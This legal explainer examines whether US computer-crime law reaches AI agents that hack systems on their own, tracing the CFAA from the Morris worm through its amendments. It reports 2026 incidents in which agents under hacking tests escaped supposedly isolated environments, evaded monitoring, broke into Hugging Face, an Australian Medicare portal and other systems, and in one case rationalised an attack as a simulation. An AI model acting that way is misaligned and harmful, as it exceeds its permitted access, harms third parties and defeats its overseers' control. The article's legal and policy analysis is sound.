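# Proposals to add recklessness standards for autonomous software to US computer-crime law

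## How US hacking law works and why AI agents strain it

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main US federal hacking statute. It makes breaking into computers a crime and lets people who suffer damage or loss from a violation sue. Congress wrote it with human intruders in mind, and the typical defendant is someone who enters a system knowing he isn't allowed to.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps on computers and networks. In 2026 such agents broke into systems that nobody had told them to enter, including a large AI company's servers and an Australian government portal. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have since introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms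 should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). An operator is the person or company that runs an agent, and a developer is the one that builds the agent or the model inside it. One company can be both, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into other people's systems.

### The parts of a hacking offence

A prosecutor has to prove each part of an offence separately, and the CFAA's technical names for those parts can mislead. The first part, a "protected computer", covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in practice includes nearly everything connected to the internet. The name can mislead because it suggests only a guarded machine in a bank or government agency, which the statute also covers.

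The entry must also be without authorization or in excess of it. Someone who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorization, because they have no permission to be in the system at all. Someone who may use part of a system exceeds authorized access by taking or changing information in a part that is off limits. The Supreme Court read that second phrase narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a license plate for money, in a database he was entitled to search for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was allowed to access the database, even though his purpose was improper.

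The offences differ in what they require beyond entry. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) identify three main kinds in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's guide to the AI incidents: entering a protected computer and obtaining information, entering with intent to defraud, and causing damage. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, such as deleted files or a crashed server. Loss means the victim's reasonable costs of investigating and repairing, plus revenue lost because service was interrupted. An intruder who only reads a few files may cause no damage but still cause a large loss, because the victim may pay heavily for an investigation. Loss matters most in civil suits, where plaintiffs usually qualify to sue by showing at least $5,000 of it within a year.

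Each of these parts can have its own mental element, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove for it. Some have none. Prosecutors generally do not have to prove, for example, that a defendant knew a purely jurisdictional fact, such as a computer's link to interstate commerce. The two parts that matter most for AI agents are the access element, which is the unauthorized entry and the state of mind required for it, and the damage element, which is the harm and the state of mind required for it. Under § 1030(a)(5)(B), the defendant must have intentionally entered the computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly caused damage. The statute therefore already includes recklessness, but only in the damage element, and lawyers disagree about whether that is enough to cover what AI agents have done.

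The requirement that unauthorized access be intentional is demanding. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites the Justice Department's charging policy, under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. A person who enters a closed directory honestly believing it is open has accessed it without authorization but has not committed a crime by doing so.

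### Five states of mind

American lawyers take most of their terms for states of mind from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes issued in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. The code distinguishes four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below them and requires no fault.

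Suppose a man burns leaves in his garden and his neighbour's fence burns down. If he lit the leaves to destroy the fence, he acted with purpose. If he only wanted to get rid of the leaves, but had heaped them against the fence and was practically certain that it would catch fire, he acted with knowledge. If he noticed the wind and the dry grass, realised that the fire might well spread and lit it anyway, he was reckless, because he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If he never thought about the wind, though a reasonable person would have checked it, he was negligent. If he had cleared the ground, wetted the grass and stood by with a hose when a freak gust carried an ember to the fence, he was not at fault, but he would still be liable for the fence under a rule of strict liability.

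The fire and the fence are the same in every version. The reckless man differs from the negligent one only because the danger occurred to him, and a prosecutor has to prove that from what he said, what he had seen before and what warnings he had received. The example also shows why it matters which part of an offence a state of mind applies to. In the third version, he lit the fire on purpose but was reckless about the fence, so a statute that punished only the purposeful destruction of fences would not apply to him.

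Under a doctrine called willful blindness, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, suggests that a court might apply the doctrine to an organization that deploys highly capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results.

### The incidents of 2026

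Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the live systems that run its service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) named no culprit, because the company did not know who was responsible, and said that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack in a supposedly isolated environment, and had reduced their usual refusals of hacking requests to see their full ability. The agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

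According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on four other services, using passwords or keys that other people had left exposed online. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

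Published figures for the scale of the incident differ. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend. Cohen and colleagues report roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, a shorter period than either company gives. The agent counts come from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped investigate the incident. He told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that some 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

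The weeks before the break-in may matter more legally than the break-in itself. On 27 June, according to the technical report, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, tightened its controls and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out a day later. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity again until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and it told Hugging Face on 20 July. The report says that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier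 response. Anyone trying to prove that OpenAI consciously ran a risk would start with these events, and would then have to show who knew about them and what that person understood.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organizations on 27 July, though it had not managed to reach one of them by publication. The other two had not noticed the access.

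In all six runs, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a configuration mistake that neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that supplied the test environment knew about. At the first organization, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The second, a security company, was affected when a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them the company's. At the third, a model that had scanned about 9,000 targets broke into an application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the models to behave as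 intended. If that is right, the fault lay with people who had not checked a connection, which looks like negligence on the ladder.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending, a task unrelated to hacking, hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company reported it to an inbox for public tip-offs and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government disclosed the breach on or shortly before 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported it in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*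 (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other Australian government systems were potentially compromised.

On 25 September OpenAI also disclosed contacts with US government websites, which were milder. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) lists two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data. The information was publicly available, and OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials and no changes to its systems. Reading public pages is not ordinarily unauthorized access, so most of this would fail as a hacking case before the question of intent arose. The exception is an attempt by the agents to hack a Department of Education website, which DiMolfetta reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026).

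*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no criminal charges had followed by 13 October 2026. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). But Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless. California has also sued, alleging that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before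 the Hugging Face attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 17 November 2026).

### A break-in that nobody chose

On 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, invited the Senate subcommittee to take any of the long reports about what happened at OpenAI and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout. Johnson quotes him as saying the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

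An employee who uses other people's credentials to enter another company's servers knows whose servers they are and decides to go in, so prosecutors can point to a person with the intent that the access element requires. They can also pursue the employer, since federal courts hold a company responsible for crimes that its staff commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Neither step is available when an AI agent replaces the employee. A program cannot stand trial, and according to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system rather than a person causes the intrusion. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in.

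Before the model in one of the Anthropic runs uploaded the malicious package, it wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. If a human tester had written those notes, a prosecutor would read them to the jury as evidence of the tester's state of mind. But they were written by a model, which a court could not convict and which may not have a state of mind.

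A conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote, so if it breaks into computers, its author programmed it to. An agent receives a goal and works out the method, which, as Alston & Bird points out, may be one that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. How much this matters depends on how much the humans specified. If a user tells an agent to hack a competitor, the user has the intent and the agent is a tool. If a user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, the argument is about how foreseeable the intrusion was. If the agent does something that nobody could reasonably have expected, intent is very hard to find, unless the operator had ignored earlier warnings or switched off safeguards. The Hugging Face incident does not fit neatly into any of these three cases, because OpenAI's staff asked for hacking of targets inside a test but not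 for the hacking that occurred.

An agent's autonomy does not defeat every claim. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case, Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI-powered browser was entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts after Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stop. The customers had consented. The trial court thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Judging by Alston & Bird's account, the court paid much more attention to Amazon's refusal of permission than to whether a human had directed each visit. But Perplexity knew of that refusal, so a human had decided to continue. Cases are harder when no one made a comparable decision, or when the only decision was to run the agent at all.

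### Four test cases

Most of the real incidents come from two large laboratories, but an amendment to the CFAA would apply to everyone. The four hypothetical cases below vary in who runs the agent, who built it and what those people had reason to expect.

In case A, a laboratory tests how well its new agent can hack. Its engineers switch off the agent's refusals and direct it at dummy targets in a test network. Somebody has mistakenly left the network open to the internet, and the agent enters a stranger's system and copies data from it. The laboratory is both operator and developer. The facts resemble Anthropic's more than OpenAI's, since the agent does not have to break out of the test network.

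In case B, a small firm buys an office agent from a software company to handle orders and invoices. An employee asks it to find out why a delivery is late. The agent finds a password in an old email, uses it to log in to the supplier's system and reads the answer there. It breaks nothing, and nobody at the firm has ever thought about hacking. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, drew attention in August to a press report of a similar incident, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

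In Case C, a volunteer developer writes an agent framework, which is reusable code for building and running agents, and publishes it for free. A stranger downloads a copy, connects it to a commercial AI model and gives it a job. While doing the job, the agent wipes a third party's server. The damage is clear, but the developer has never heard of the operator, earns nothing from the code and cannot switch the copy off.

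In case D, a company hires a penetration tester to attack its systems and report their weaknesses. The contract lists the systems the tester may attack, called the scope. The tester gives this list to an agent and starts it. Some hours later, the agent follows a connection from a listed system to an unlisted one and breaks into that too, using the same methods that were lawful on the listed system. If the unlisted system belongs to the company, the argument will be about how far the company's permission went. If it belongs to someone else, the tester never had permission to attack it. The tester knew exactly which systems were in scope, and will have to explain why a written list seemed enough to keep the agent to them.

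## How Congress dealt with self-spreading programs, 1986 to 2008

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It went further than he intended and crashed machines across the United States. His was the first such case under US hacking law, and the courts used it to decide which parts of the offence required intent. Congress then rewrote the provision he had broken, § 1030(a)(5), in 1994, 1996, 2001 and 2008. Between 1994 and 1996, recklessly sending out a harmful program was a federal crime, whether or not the sender had broken into a computer.

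### The Morris worm

Morris wanted to expose weak security on computer networks, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. He gave the worm four ways into a machine: a bug in a mail program, a bug in a program for looking up other users, a feature that let people with privileges on one computer use another without a password, and password guessing. He released it from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell.

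Morris did not want the worm to crash computers. He designed it to use little computing time, and he knew that several copies on one machine would slow the machine down and eventually crash it. The worm therefore checked whether each computer already had a copy, and moved on if the computer reported one. But another programmer could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check computers. He had also expected copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, typically every week or two, but the worm reinfected machines much faster than that.

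Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury found Morris guilty, and the court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

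Robert Morris's state of mind about the crashes his 1988 worm caused lies between recklessness and negligence. He knew that duplicate copies could crash a machine and deliberately allowed some, which suggests recklessness, but he had also taken precautions and miscalculated, which looks more like negligence. The appeals court did not have to choose because it held that the government did not need to prove any state of mind about the damage.

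### Why intent covered the entry and not the damage

The 1986 version of § 1030(a)(5) applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of at least $1,000 within a year. Federal interest computers were, broadly, those that the government or a bank used and those involved in an offence that crossed state lines. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole provision, so the government had to prove he also meant to cause the damage. The government replied that "intentionally" applied only to the access, because a comma separated the access from the damage.

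The judges did not think a comma could settle the matter, so they turned to the history of the text. In the 1984 statute, Congress had written "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the harm. In 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" and wrote it only before the access. The Senate Judiciary Committee had explained that year, in discussing a neighbouring provision, that it wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, such as stumbling into another person's files. That concern was about access, and the court concluded that the intent requirement applied to the access and not to the harm.

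Some evidence supported Morris. The House committee had called the offence a "malicious damage" felony, and the Senate committee had described it as aimed at people who intentionally damage data. He also argued that other provisions stated two mental elements because they used two different standards, so Congress had to write both down. The court answered that the 1984 text had used the same standard twice, which showed that Congress repeated the word when it wanted the requirement to cover both parts of the offence. That is a reasonable inference, though the judges conceded that some of the committees' language arguably supported Morris.

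The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Sablan* (1996). Kerr (2018) cites that case when observing that defendants had contested the mental element of unauthorized-access laws only where the offence also required damage. These defendants admitted knowing they had no permission to access the computer but denied intending to harm it.

Morris also contested the access element. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the same network, and argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, which this provision did not punish. The court pointed out that he had used holes in the mail and lookup programs to get into other computers, rather than using the programs to send mail or find people. He had also designed the worm to spread to machines where he had no account.

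The judges never asked whether the worm's entries were attributable to Morris. He had not chosen each machine, but he had built the worm to break in, so his intent to enter was easy to establish. The operator of an AI agent that breaks in without being told to has no comparable intent.

### The reckless-transmission clause of 1994

Congress began looking for new wording while the Morris case was still in the courts. Malone and Levary discuss two bills from 1989, the Computer Virus Eradication Act and the Computer Protection Act. In May 1989, Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, opened the *Hearing on Computer Viruses* before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Technology and the Law. The witnesses included the director of the FBI.

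Leahy introduced his own bill in April 1990. It would have made sending out a program a felony if the sender intended harm, and a misdemeanor if he acted with "reckless disregard for whether" harm would follow. It would also have extended "access" to include sending a program that the sender "intends, or reasonably expects" to do significant damage, even if he never got into the receiving computer. CuD's *Computer Abuse Act Amendment* (1990), an online newsletter's reprint of the bill with commentary, complained that it did not do enough to clear up ambiguities that gave federal agents broad powers over people who merely seemed dangerous. The Senate took the bill up on 25 October 1990, according to the index in GovInfo's *Computer Abuse Act*, but it did not become law.

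The idea returned four years later in *Public Law 103-322* (1994), a large crime bill that President Clinton signed on 13 September. Congress replaced § 1030(a)(5) with two offences, both based on sending code rather than on entering a computer. The felony required intent to cause damage or to deny people the use of a computer. The misdemeanor, which carried up to one year in prison, applied to a person who knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command with "reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the same harm.

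That wording is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness and tighter than Leahy's 1990 version, which did not say how large the risk must be or that it must be unjustifiable. The offence also required that the harmful part of the transmission arrive without the permission of whoever was responsible for the receiving computer, and that it either cause at least $1,000 of loss or damage within a year or affect someone's medical care. Congress did not specify what mental state the sender had to have about the lack of permission.

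A programmer who emailed a free utility to strangers around the country, suspecting that it might wipe their disks, probably committed no offence under the 1986 law, because he had not entered anyone's computer. Under the 1994 clause, he was guilty if the program wiped the disks and the losses were large enough. The prosecutor still had to prove that he had knowingly sent the program and disregarded the danger, but not that he had intended to enter a computer.

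For someone like Morris, however, the 1994 law was more lenient. He had faced up to five years in prison for breaking in and causing damage, whether or not he intended or foresaw the damage. Under the new law, he would have faced at most a year if a jury found him reckless, and no penalty under this provision if it found that he had only miscalculated.

The same Act created the private right to sue under the CFAA but excluded victims of reckless transmission from it. Yet the Act's next sentence set a rule for damages in some of the excluded cases. The most likely explanation is that the drafters added the exclusion late and missed the cross-reference.

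### The 1996 rewrite

The clause lasted about 25 months. Its replacement began as a bill by Leahy and two Republican senators, Jon Kyl of Arizona and Charles Grassley of Iowa, and became law on 11 October 1996 as part of the *Economic Espionage Act of 1996*. It divided § 1030(a)(5) into the three offences that still exist. The first punishes anyone who knowingly transmits code and intentionally causes damage. The second, now § 1030(a)(5)(B), punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. The third covers the same kind of entry when it causes damage, regardless of the intruder's state of mind about the damage.

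The Senate Judiciary Committee explained the reasons in its report on the bill, *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996). The committee divided people into insiders, who are allowed to use a computer, and outside hackers, who are not. Insiders would be criminally liable only for damage they intended, while outside hackers would be liable for any damage they caused, because "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". The committee thought the 1994 approach encouraged hackers to break in, since they knew that any damage they did would be a crime only if it was intentional or reckless.

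This is a good argument for punishing intruders who cause accidental damage, but not for leaving other people free to send out programs they know may do serious harm. The committee could have kept the 1994 misdemeanor alongside its new offenses, perhaps limiting it to people outside the organization that suffered the damage, but it did not discuss that option in its report. Section 1030(a)(5) again did not cover the programmer with the free utility, since he had neither broken in nor intended any damage.

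The case for removing insiders was stronger, because the 1994 clause did not distinguish an attacker from an employee using the office network. Few people would want to prosecute an employee who knew that floppy disks often carried viruses and copied a file from one without scanning it. But if a virus spread, that employee might have been guilty, provided the prosecutor could show that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

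The committee also complained of two technical flaws in the 1994 text. Congress had changed which computers the provision covered and accidentally removed protection from government and bank computers that were not used in interstate communications. The text also did not make clear what counted as damage. The committee described intruders who alter a login program to record passwords, collect the passwords and then restore the program. These intruders arguably leave no damage, yet every user needs a new password and the administrator has to secure the system again. The bill defined damage as an impairment to data, programs, systems or information that caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, affected medical care, injured someone, or threatened public health or safety. It also let victims of reckless damage sue, provided that the damage followed an intentional break-in.

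The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 18 September 1996. In the Congressional Record (1996), Kyl discussed data theft, extortion and hackers who steal computing time. Leahy explained that hackers who break in would be liable for "any reckless or other damage". Neither mentioned that the bill repealed the offence of reckless transmission, an offence Leahy had first proposed.

### Damage, loss and thresholds in 2001 and 2008

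Later amendments did not change the three mental elements, but they changed how much harm the government has to prove. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress gave damage its present definition, which includes no minimum loss. It moved the $5,000 loss and the other serious results to a separate list, and prosecutors had to prove one of them. Congress also added damage to government systems used for justice, defence or national security to that list, and defined loss for the first time.

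The 2001 Act also allowed the government, but not private plaintiffs, to add together losses from related conduct that affected several computers. That helps in worm cases, where each victim may lose little. Congress also doubled the maximum sentence for intentional damage. A manual by the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section, written before the 2008 changes, lists maximum terms of ten years for intentional damage, five for reckless damage and one for the third offence. Another clause of the Act barred CFAA suits over negligently designed hardware and software.

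According to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code, Congress renumbered the three offences in 2008 and moved the list of serious results into the sentencing provisions. An intruder who recklessly causes damage now commits at least a misdemeanor, even if the loss is below $5,000, and a felony if one of the listed results follows. Congress also added damage to ten or more protected computers within a year to the list. This suits self-spreading programs because nobody has to add up the victims' costs. For the third offence, the government must now prove loss as well as damage, but the loss can be of any amount.

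The table lists the maximum prison terms for a first conviction, excluding the higher maximums that apply when intentional damage leads to serious injury or death.

| Version | Conduct | Mental element for access | Mental element for damage | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Entering without authorization and causing damage or blocking use | Intent | None | 5 years |
| 1994, felony | Knowingly transmitting harmful code | No access required | Intent | 5 years |
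| 1994, misdemeanor | Knowingly transmitting harmful code | No access required | Recklessness | 1 year |
| Since 1996, first offence | Knowingly transmitting code that causes damage | No access required | Intent | 5 years; 10 from 2001; since 2008, 10 with a listed result and otherwise 1 |
| Since 1996, second offence | Entering without authorization and causing damage | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years; since 2008, 5 with a listed result and otherwise 1 |
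| Since 1996, third offence | Entering without authorization and causing damage (since 2008, damage and loss) | Intent | None | 1 year |

### What Congress decided, and what it never discussed

Congress once had a reckless-release offence and gave it up, but the record gives opponents of a new one little support for arguing that Congress rejected the idea. The 1996 committee rebuilt the provision around trespass, and the reckless-release offence did not fit because it did not require trespass. The committee did not find that the clause had caught the wrong people or discouraged useful work. Courts also had little opportunity to work out what the clause meant, since the Congressional Budget Office reported in 1996 that fewer than 50 people a year were convicted of existing computer-related crimes.

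Supporters cannot simply reuse the old clause either, because it covered the risk of damaging data or denying people the use of a computer. An agent that breaks in and only copies files, as in case A, might do neither.

Congress's 1986 decision is a more serious obstacle to proposals that would attach recklessness to the access element. Congress chose the word "intentionally" so that careless entry would not be a crime. Carelessness is closer to negligence than to recklessness, so a sponsor could argue that the committee was not thinking of people who foresaw a break-in and went ahead. But the committee wrote that prosecutions should focus on people who show "a clear intent to enter", and someone who merely accepts the risk that an agent will break in does not have that intent.

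## What the federal statute already punishes as reckless

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for members of Congress, lists seven categories of conduct that the CFAA prohibits. Only one offence, § 1030(a)(5)(B), includes recklessness in its definition. Some lawyers think a prosecutor could already use it against a laboratory whose agent breaks into other people's systems, but a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit would not try. Such a prosecution would be difficult because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the defendant must still have entered the computer on purpose.

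### Intentional entry, reckless damage

The three offences that Congress created in 1996 are labelled (A), (B) and (C) in the official text on govinfo, the federal government's publications site. Offence (A) is sending code to cause damage on purpose, with or without accessing the computer. Offence (B) applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Offence (C) requires the same intentional access, followed by damage and loss, but the person need not have intended either or been reckless about them. This wording was still in force on 11 November 2026, when CustomsMobile, a site that republishes the U.S. Code, last checked it for updates.

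Under the Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction on (B) for trials in the western states, the government must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. It must then prove that, as a result of "the defendant's access", he recklessly impaired data, a program or a system.

Suppose a man breaks into a hospital's network using a tool that he knows may crash the server. If the server crashes, he is guilty under § 1030(a)(5)(B), even though he hoped it would keep running. Now suppose a company starts an agent that it knows may break into other people's networks, and the agent breaks into the same hospital's network and crashes the server. The company was reckless about whether a break-in would happen at all. Nothing in § 1030(a)(5) makes that a crime, and the proposals address this gap.

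Offences (B) and (C) are also narrower than the rest of the statute because they cover entry without authorization but not exceeding authorized access. Congress wanted to hold insiders liable only for damage they intended. If an agent has a legitimate account on a system and recklessly deletes files in a part that is off limits, its operator has a defence under (B) regardless of intent.

The sentence depends largely on the harm. A first offence under (B) carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if it causes one of six listed harms. The most common is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others are actual or potential interference with someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to a government computer used for justice, defence or national security, and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. The same harms raise the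 maximum for (A), but not for (C). People with an earlier CFAA conviction face up to 20 years under (A) or (B) and up to 10 under (C).

Victims can sue over these offences if one of the first five harms occurred. Damage to ten computers does not qualify on its own, so a company that lost only a few hundred dollars to a spreading program would normally need to show one of the other harms.

Recklessness appears once more in the sentencing rules. If someone who violates (A) knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, the maximum sentence rises to 20 years, or to life if the victim dies. But this applies only to people who damaged a computer on purpose. An intruder who breaks into a hospital's system and recklessly disables a ventilator, without meaning to damage anything, faces up to five years under (B) however badly the patient is hurt. The enhancement therefore covers few cases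 in which an agent causes harm that nobody intended.

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents took information and left the systems working, so § 1030(a)(2) fits better than any of the damage offences. A person violates it by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information from a protected computer. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove damage or loss. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison, or five if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A laboratory that wants to know how well its product can hack arguably has a commercial motive, but this offence, too, requires intent to enter.

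### Case A under each provision

In case A, engineers direct an agent at dummy targets, but it enters a stranger's system and copies data.

The prosecutor could prove the first half of (A), since the engineers knowingly sent the agent its commands, but he would also have to prove that they intended damage, and they did not. Even if they had told the agent to wreck the dummy targets, those machines belonged to the laboratory, so a court would have no wrongful intent to transfer to the stranger's. Copying data ordinarily leaves it intact anyway, though an agent that changed passwords or planted code while breaking in might have caused damage.

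A charge under (B) fails because the agent only copied data, which caused no damage, and because nobody at the laboratory meant to enter the stranger's system. If the agent had also wiped the disk, there would be damage, and the engineers might well have been reckless about it, but the prosecutor still could not prove intentional entry. A charge under (C) would fail for the same reason. Although (C) requires no mental state for the damage, the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant meant to get in.

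That leaves (a)(2). The agent reached a protected computer without permission and obtained information from it, so every element is met except the engineers' intent. They would have committed the offence if they had done this themselves, knowing whose system it was.

Suppose instead that the engineers typed in the target's address themselves, believing it belonged to one of their dummy computers when it belonged to a stranger's. A prosecutor could argue that the access was intentional, because they meant the agent to enter the computer at that address. The dispute would then be about whether they knew they had no permission.

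### Whether running a dangerous agent is enough

Cohen and colleagues think (B) may already be enough. They imagine a company that sets a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside. A prosecutor or civil plaintiff could argue that the company recklessly disregarded a known risk, a theory Cohen and colleagues call plausible.

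That fairly describes recklessness, but it does not establish intentional access, and neither do the two precedents cited. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia found that the complaint adequately alleged intent where the carmaker had accessed a vehicle's system by sending a remote software update and caused damage it had not intended. In the Morris case, the defendant had built his worm to break into computers. These cases support the point that a defendant can be liable for damage he did not want, but they are little help in deciding whether a company is liable when it did not want the access.

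Leonard Bailey, who formerly headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. He also doubted that an amendment would achieve much, because Congress is meant to write hacking statutes without singling out a particular technology. According to Johnson, nobody at the AI companies had directed or even suggested the break-ins, and the companies would almost certainly rely on that if charged.

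Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a commentary by Mike Masnick, describes Bailey's conclusion as the general consensus and adds that the agents did little damage compared with the Morris worm. Masnick also repeats a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that prosecutors might be more eager to prosecute if the agents had hit critical infrastructure or had come from a Chinese company. They probably would be. An attack on critical infrastructure would also make it easier to prove damage and one of the listed harms, but it would not show that anyone had intended the entry.

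Bailey's argument about case A fits the text of the statute better than Cohen and colleagues' does. Their theory would work for an operator who intended his agent to enter someone else's system and was reckless about the damage it might cause there.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent's break-in also raises the question of who entered the computer. The Ninth Circuit addressed this on 4 August 2026, when it threw out the preliminary injunction Amazon had won against Perplexity.

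Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser runs on the customer's own computer, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Despite Amazon's objections, Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant an identifying label that would have let Amazon block it.

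Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for what the Assistant did because Perplexity's servers directed it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. It said that software has no intent of its own, so any intent belonged to the user who directed it.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the panel sided with Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Access means entering a computer system or a part of one. On this record, the customers entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions but did not enter the servers itself.

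The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil CFAA cases, because the same words define the crime. Smith pointed out that if Perplexity's access had been unlawful, its customers might have been guilty of conspiring in it or aiding it merely by asking an agent to shop for them. The panel rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law for the same reason as the federal claim.

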